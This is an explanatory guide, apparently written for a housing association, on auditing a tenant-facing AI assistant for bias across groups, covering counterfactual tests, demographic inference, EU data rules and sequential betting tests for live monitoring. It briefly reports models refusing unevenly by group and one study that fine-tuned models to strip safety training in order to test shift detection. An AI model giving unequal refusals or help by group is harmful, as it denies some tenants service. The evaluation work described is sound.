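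Other requests should be refused, and a group can lose out when the model complies. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 harmful requests from an existing dataset, such as one for an essay on why a group shouldn't hold important jobs, and filled in 41 different groups. The three models they tested, all from 2024, refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender people. They refused less often for Americans, Canadians, French people and Taoists, and for men and women in general, though GPT-4o's gender differences could have been due to chance. The researchers also counted partial refusals, in which a model adds a warning and then writes the harmful text anyway. Counting only apologies would treat some of these as successful refusals.

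The association can test for both problems with notices for a shared laundry room. It could ask the assistant to write that families of a certain nationality aren't welcome there, and repeat the request for 20 nationalities. The assistant should refuse every request. The association could then ask for invitations to an Eid lunch, a Diwali party and a carol service, and the assistant should write all three. Both tests should run through the whole system, including the inline detector, because a detector that raises more false alarms for one group can block that group's invitations even if the model writes them.

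### What a changed name leaves out

Counterfactual tests often rely on names, but a name is a weak signal of a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with three other signals: dialect, earlier conversations and a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". The study used 14.8 million prompts asking three models for advice on health, salaries and the law. When prompted to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 correctly identified Black users 99% of the time from a plain statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names.

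The signals also gave contradictory results. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type that Tonneau and colleagues examined, one signal indicated that Black users got more favourable answers and another indicated the opposite, by more than chance would explain. A test using a single signal would have disagreed with the majority about the direction of racial bias 32% of the time and of gender bias 23% of the time. These aren't true error rates, because the majority isn't necessarily right, but they show how much the result depends on the choice of signal.

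Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that occur in real conversations and reporting the result for each. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses this kind of design, with more than 24,000 responses to users who either write in a dialect or state their identity. The association's assistant receives the name on the tenant's account and the text of the message, so the signals to test are the name and the wording.

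Changing only the name in a message misses bias against the way people write, because the rest of the wording stays the same. The Amazon chatbot that failed when shoppers left out "is" would have passed such a test. A model can show this bias without recognising the group. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, OLMo-2 never guessed that a user was Black from African American English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. LangFair's search for protected words wouldn't help, because a message in dialect may contain none, and LangFair would then skip the paired comparison. The association would need to write dialect versions separately, ideally with tenants who speak the dialect.

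Another limit is that a team can replay only the first message of a conversation. If one version of an enquiry gets an appointment and the other gets a question about the tenant's heating habits, the tenants' next messages would differ. Eloundou and colleagues therefore tested only first messages. But in Hida and colleagues' simulated conversations, some biased answers first appeared after the fifth turn. A second language model could play the tenant, but it might also behave differently under different names, and the association couldn't easily tell which model had caused the difference.

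Paired tests also hold the topic constant, but real groups often need help with different things. Suppose the assistant answers enquiries about damp badly for everyone, and most of those enquiries come from group B. Every counterfactual pair could match, and group B would still get worse replies on average. To detect this, the association has to compare the replies each group actually receives.

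## Monitoring group differences in live traffic

The association can compare the replies each group receives by recording a few numbers for every reply, along with the tenant's group, and following each group's averages over time. One comparison at launch isn't enough, because a system's fairness can change later. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that the fairness of the agency's system changed between 2017 and 2022, although nobody had documented any retraining or other deliberate change.

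### What to track for each group

| Measure | What a gap may show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | One group gets more biased replies | The detector may make more mistakes on one group's replies |
| Refusal rate | One group gets less help | One group may send more requests that the assistant should refuse |
| Reply length | One group gets less detail | A short reply can be the better one |
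| Complaints | One group is less satisfied | People who expect nothing from a complaint don't make one |
| Share marked urgent | One group waits longer for repairs | The groups may have different needs |

All of these except complaints are available as soon as the assistant has replied. None of them would reliably catch the dripping-tap replies. The reply that offers a plumber on Thursday has 14 words, and the one that points to the website has 13. The association should therefore add its own measure, such as the share of replies that only refer the tenant to the website. A simple program can recognise most of those replies.

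The number of enquiries from each group is also worth tracking. If tenants in group B give up on the assistant and phone instead, the remaining replies may look better even as the service gets worse.

### Where group labels come from

Asking tenants is the most direct way to learn their group, but many don't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 60% of group B's tenants filled in the association's equality form, mostly people who write fluent English, and 7% of the replies they receive are website-only. Among the other 40%, the rate is 14.5%. The association would measure a rate of 7% for group B, when the true rate is 10%.

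Tenants also mention their group in messages, for example by writing that they can't get their wheelchair past the bins. These mentions are usually reliable but rare, and a program can easily attach them to the wrong person. If a tenant complains about "the Polish family upstairs", the program might record the tenant as Polish. Mentions work better for sorting replies by the group being discussed.

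A program can also guess a tenant's group from their name, but accuracy depends on the attribute. Most disabilities can't be guessed from a name at all. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), a GPT model that saw only the names of 263 users of X got their gender right 94% of the time and their race or ethnicity 69% of the time. Its age guesses were off by about ten years on average.

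Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 10% of group B's replies and 5% of group A's are website-only. One in five tenants whom the program labels group B really belongs to group A, and one in ten whom it labels group A really belongs to group B. The measured rates are then:

Labelled group B: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%

Labelled group A: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%

Guessing race from names can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is, for example 3.5 points instead of 5. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this effect on nearly 20,000 voters in North Carolina, where the public voter file records the race people report and often their party. Every tool that assigned one race to each name understated the gap between white and Black voters in Democratic registration, by 36% to 65%.

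Missing guesses can also distort a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the language models Pipal and colleagues tested, labelled only half of the voters because it often refused or answered "Unknown". It was 89% accurate on that half, while an older tool was 94% accurate on the half it was most confident about. Haiku also answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so its labels overstated the true 4.3-year age gap between white and Black voters by six years.

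Marriage causes another kind of error in inferring race from names. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that a standard method using surname, first name and neighbourhood correctly identified 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women, partly because many women take the surname of a husband of another race. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with a man of another race, the method was right 11% of the time with their current surnames and 51% of the time with their earlier ones.

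BIRDiE, a statistical correction, uses the outcome itself to improve the estimate for each group. It came very close to the true gap in party registration in Pipal and colleagues' test, but it assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the surname once race and place are known. Dasanaike found that married surnames break this assumption, and that BIRDiE's estimates nearly doubled the gender gap in partisanship among Asian voters. The assumption may also fail for the association, because its assistant receives the tenant's name and might react to it directly. If the association only wants to know whether the assistant reacts to names, the name itself is the right label, whatever group the tenant belongs to.

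### Sensitive data under the amended AI Act

The EU gives special protection to data about religion and ethnic origin. The list reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* also includes political opinions, trade-union membership, genetic data, some biometric data, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't on the list, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them. Disability usually counts as health data, and a religion guessed from a name may well count as sensitive data.

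The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them, a special legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends that basis to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. An association in an EU country could therefore rely on it, but a British landlord would have to follow UK law.

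The processing must be strictly necessary, and the possible bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Missed gas leaks would clearly qualify, whereas a slightly colder greeting might not. Article 4a, the new article, then sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and the data have strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
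3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data.

The first condition suggests trying counterfactual pairs before using real tenants' data, because the pairs are synthetic, although they can't replace live monitoring. The fourth seems to rule out sending a list of tenants to an outside company's language model to guess their ethnicity. The fifth is hard to reconcile with continuous monitoring, but the association could keep running totals for each group and delete the individual labels. The article doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

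According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection board and supervisor recommended in January that such processing of sensitive data remain limited to what is strictly necessary and that the law clearly define its scope. The final text keeps the necessity test but covers all types of AI systems. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards.

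### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

Suppose the association compares the two groups every morning with a standard significance test and investigates whenever the p-value is below 0.05. If it tests only the previous day's replies, a perfectly fair assistant will cause a false alarm on one day in 20, or about 18 times a year.

Repeatedly testing all the replies since launch raises the chance of a false alarm, even though the sample keeps growing, because each test gives random variation another chance to cross the significance threshold. With equal numbers of replies between tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and 32% after 50, and it continues towards 100%. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, a standard confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

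One remedy is to make the test stricter with each batch of replies. The association could set the threshold at 2.5% for the first batch and halve it for each later one, so that the thresholds never add up to more than 5%. By the tenth batch, the threshold would be about 0.005%, so the test would hardly ever detect a problem that began late. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compared uncorrected repeated testing and the halving method with a sequential test, which stays valid however often one looks at the data. Uncorrected testing produced far too many false alarms. The halving method usually controlled them but took longer than the sequential test to detect unfairness.

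### The betting test

Chugg and colleagues' test imagines a gambler who suspects that the assistant is unfair and bets on its next replies. The association takes one new reply to each group at a time. Y0 is 1 if the reply to group B is website-only and 0 otherwise, and Y1 is the same for group A. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before seeing each pair, she chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1, and afterwards her wealth changes:

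new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(Y0 − Y1))

A positive stake is a bet that group B has the higher rate, and a negative one is a bet on group A. With λ = 0.36, there are three possible results:

| Result of the pair | Y0 − Y1 | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only group B's reply is website-only | 1 | 1.36 |
| Both are, or neither is | 0 | 1 |
| Only group A's reply is website-only | −1 | 0.64 |

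If the first four pairs give a win, a tie, a loss and a win, her wealth goes from 1 to 1.36, stays there, falls to 0.87 and rises to 1.18. The alarm sounds when her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20, which would take her ten wins without a loss to reach.

When an assistant is fair, the gambler is equally likely to win or lose each bet, so no stake makes money on average and her wealth rarely reaches £20. If 1,000 gamblers each bet on a different fair assistant, starting with £1 and stopping if they reach £20, they have £1,000 between them on average at any time. If more than 50 typically reached £20, those alone would hold more than £1,000. So on average at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%, reach £20, even if they play forever. This result, Ville's inequality, lets the association check the gambler's wealth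 after every reply.

If the assistant is unfair, her wealth tends to grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on the stake. Let p0 and p1 be the true rates for groups B and A. The average growth in the logarithm of her wealth per pair is:

p0(1 − p1) × ln(1 + λ) + p1(1 − p0) × ln(1 − λ)

Dividing ln(20), which is about 3, by this number gives the approximate number of pairs needed. The table uses the best fixed stake in two cases:

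| | Website-only replies | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for group B | 10% | 0.6% |
| Rate for group A | 5% | 0.4% |
| Best fixed λ | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Average log growth per pair | 0.0091 | 0.00020 |
| Pairs needed | about 330 | about 15,000 |
| Time for group B to send that many enquiries | under an hour | about a day and a half |

These are approximations from average growth, and a single run could easily take half or twice as long. Complaints would also arrive some time after the replies. The name-based labels from the earlier example change the measured rates from 10% and 5% to 9% and 5.5%, which would roughly double the number of pairs from 330 to 650.

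The association doesn't know the best stake in advance, and staking too much is worse than staking too little. With λ = 0.8, the gambler would tend to lose money even though group B's rate is twice group A's, because each loss would cost her 80% of her wealth. Chugg and colleagues start λ at 0 and adjust it after every pair, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. Learning the stake takes time, so a real test would usually need more pairs than the table shows.

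### Adapting the test to the association

Group A sends four times as many enquiries as group B. Chugg and colleagues describe a version of the test that compares averages, so the association could compare each reply to group B with the average of four replies to group A. This would be less noisy than waiting for one reply to each group and ignoring the rest. The test also accepts numbers between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no outcomes. To test reply length, the association could divide the word count by 400 and count replies longer than 400 words as 1.

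Because small differences may not matter to the association, it can set a tolerance ε, such as two percentage points, and subtract it in the bet, so that the gambler profits only from a larger gap. She has to place one bet in each direction, and the alarm sounds when either reaches 2/α, or 40. Detecting the gap between 10% and 5% would then take about 1,100 pairs instead of 330. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested a different sequential method with a tolerance, which often reached no conclusion when the true gap was close to the limit. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the gap is acceptable.

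Pitsiorlas and colleagues also needed more data to compare recall than selection rates, because only truly positive cases count towards recall. To measure recall, the association would also have to wait for the engineers' visits, so it could test the share of enquiries marked urgent as a quicker but rougher signal. If the assistant raised no false alarms, its miss rates of 10% and 25% would give urgent shares of 4.5% for group A and 3.75% for group B. The test would need about 8,400 pairs to detect this difference, slightly less than a day of group B's traffic.

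If the association tests five measures at once, a Bonferroni correction gives each an α of 0.01, so each alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100 instead of 20. Because the wealth grows exponentially, this fivefold increase in the threshold requires only about 50% more data. Detecting the website-only gap would take about 500 pairs instead of 330. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes a monitor of harm rates that divides its error budget among groups in the same way.

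Chugg and colleagues tested their method on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance, but not on text. The same arithmetic applies to text once each reply has a number, but messages can arrive in clusters. One angry tenant may send 30 messages in an evening, and a burst pipe can produce dozens of similar enquiries from one block. Neighbours' outcomes tend to be correlated in such cases, which weakens the guarantee about false alarms. Counting each tenant once a day, or each block once during an incident, would reduce this problem.

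### Estimating the gap as it changes

The betting test raises an alarm but doesn't estimate the size of the gap. Runtime monitors estimate it with an interval that they update after every event. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two guarantees in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*. With a pointwise monitor, the interval at any given moment has, say, a 95% probability of containing the true gap. With a uniform monitor, there is a 95% probability that every interval contains it, including future ones, so the intervals are wider. After 500 replies to each group, an ordinary pointwise interval for a gap of five points would run from about two to eight.

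Someone who reads the interval once for a quarterly report can use a pointwise monitor. An automatic alarm needs a uniform one because a pointwise monitor that runs forever will almost certainly be wrong at some point (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025, *Algorithmic Fairness*). Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated their monitors on models of bank lending and college admissions, where each update took less than a millisecond. They assume that the system's underlying probabilities stay fixed.

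An earlier paper, *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023), drops that assumption and estimates how fair a system is now, while the system's own decisions are changing the population. In its lending example, a borrower who defaults loses a point of credit score, which lowers the average score of a group of N people by 1/N. The monitor adds up these changes so that it can use old observations to estimate today's difference between the groups' average scores.

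This requires a rule for how each event changes the average, and the association has none. It can't tell how much one unhelpful reply reduces a tenant's willingness to report the next leak. Every monitor needs some assumptions. Cano and colleagues give the example of a coin that always lands tails until some unknown moment and always lands heads afterwards. A monitor can't predict the long-run average from the tails it has recorded, however many there are.

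Commercial products usually take a simpler approach and recompute the metrics for a recent window of data. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which runs AWS's hourly bias checks, alerts the team if the confidence interval for a window falls outside an allowed range. *FairMon* (2026) presents a research tool that plots such metrics over time, using records from COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending.

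If a fault opened a 14-point gap yesterday, a one-day window shows all of it, but a seven-day window shows only about two points. But a one-day window is noisier and may miss a small gap that persists for weeks. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* proposes a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect such gaps. For example, the association could tolerate a gap of two points a day and add each day's gap minus two points to a running total that can't fall below zero. Daily gaps of 3, 4, 3 and 4 points would give totals of 1, 3, 4 and 6. An alarm set at a total of 5 would sound on the fourth day, even though no daily gap exceeded a limit of five points.

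Small groups can disappear from these displays. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a service that leaves out any group with too few cases. On US census data, a minimum of 500 cases removed two racial groups of 311 and 271 people and reduced the reported gap from 0.330 to 0.288. The paper presents this as a way to remove noise, but it would leave the people in those groups unmonitored. The association should show small groups with wide intervals, or collect their replies over a longer period.

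### Changes in traffic or model version

A cold night may double the share of repair enquiries that the assistant marks urgent. The betting test compares replies from about the same time, so a change that affects both groups equally doesn't favour either bet. However, a change that affects only one group can trigger an alarm even when the assistant hasn't changed. For example, the first freezing night could do this if group B's buildings have older boilers.

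A long fair period can delay an alarm. Suppose the gambler keeps her stake at 0.36 while 5% of the replies to both groups are website-only. After 1,000 pairs, her wealth will typically have fallen to about 0.0015. If group B's rate then rises to 10%, she needs about 1,040 more pairs to reach 20, compared with 330 without the fair period. Chugg and colleagues' method loses much less because the learned stake tends to stay near zero when there is no gap. In one experiment, they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, and the test still detected the change while keeping false alarms within the limit.

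It also makes sense to start a new test with a wealth of 1 whenever the model, instructions or documents change. The association should record the version with every reply so that it can separate the results by version. Each new test adds a risk of a false alarm. At α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 independent monthly tests can reach 46%, so frequent restarts call for a smaller α.

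Before a new version reaches tenants, a betting test can also compare it with the old one. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, gave both versions the same prompts, scored the answers for toxicity and bet on the difference. A small neural network trained on earlier batches set the bets. The researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, saving ten copies of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of cases even with the copies most similar to the original, using at most 2,000 samples. It needed fewer samples for larger changes. When the model hadn't changed, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

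The association could run this test on stored enquiries and replace the toxicity score with one for website-only replies. It should test group B's enquiries separately, because they make up a fifth of the traffic and a ten-point change in that group alone would look like a two-point change overall.

If the new version passes, the association could give it to a random 10% of tenants for a week and keep the rest on the old one. Both groups would have the same weather, whereas a comparison before and after the switch would mix the effect of the new model with that of the weather.

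### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm shows that the groups' rates differ, but the reason may be that they ask different things. Suppose the assistant gives website-only replies to 2% of repair enquiries and 22% of questions about rent, whichever group the tenant belongs to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair enquiries | 85% | 60% |
| Rent questions | 15% | 40% |
| Website-only replies | 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 22% = 5% | 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 22% = 10% |

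These are the same rates as in the earlier example, so the test would sound an alarm after about 330 pairs. Pairing enquiries on the same topic would remove the gap, but there would still be a problem, because tenants in group B are twice as likely to get only a link. The solution would be to write better answers about rent, rather than to look for a reaction to group B's names.

The topic labels may also hide bias. If the assistant misunderstands a dialect common in group B and files some of that group's repair reports under "general questions", the comparison of repair enquiries will omit those reports. Staff should label a sample of messages by hand before trusting such a comparison.

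After an alarm, the association could take these steps:

1. Check that the data are sound. A new form may have changed who reports their group, or a software update may have stopped logging some replies. If the alarm concerns flag rates, correct them with the detector's error rates for each group.
2. Find out when the gap began by plotting the gambler's wealth and the daily rates next to the dates of model updates, edited instructions, new documents and cold weather.
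3. Compare the groups within each topic, language and estate.
4. Have staff read perhaps 50 replies to each group without knowing which group the tenant belongs to.
5. Replay some of the enquiries as counterfactual pairs, with only the name or the wording changed.
6. Fix the cause, contact tenants who got a poor reply, and start a new test.

A serious alarm may justify acting before these steps are complete. *AI Insights* recommends investigating minor breaches and acting immediately on major ones. For critical applications, it recommends returning automatically to the last version known to be fair. The association could do this if the gap appeared with a new model and the vendor still offers the old one. Switching back wouldn't help if the cause were an old leaflet or a change in what tenants ask.

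If the urgent label triggers the alarm, the association should act before it knows why. Staff could read every routine enquiry that mentions gas, heating or water, from both groups, until they find the cause. *AI Insights* also recommends recording the metrics that triggered each incident, the response, the root cause and the measures taken to prevent another. Staff who see a similar alarm next winter can then check last year's cause first.
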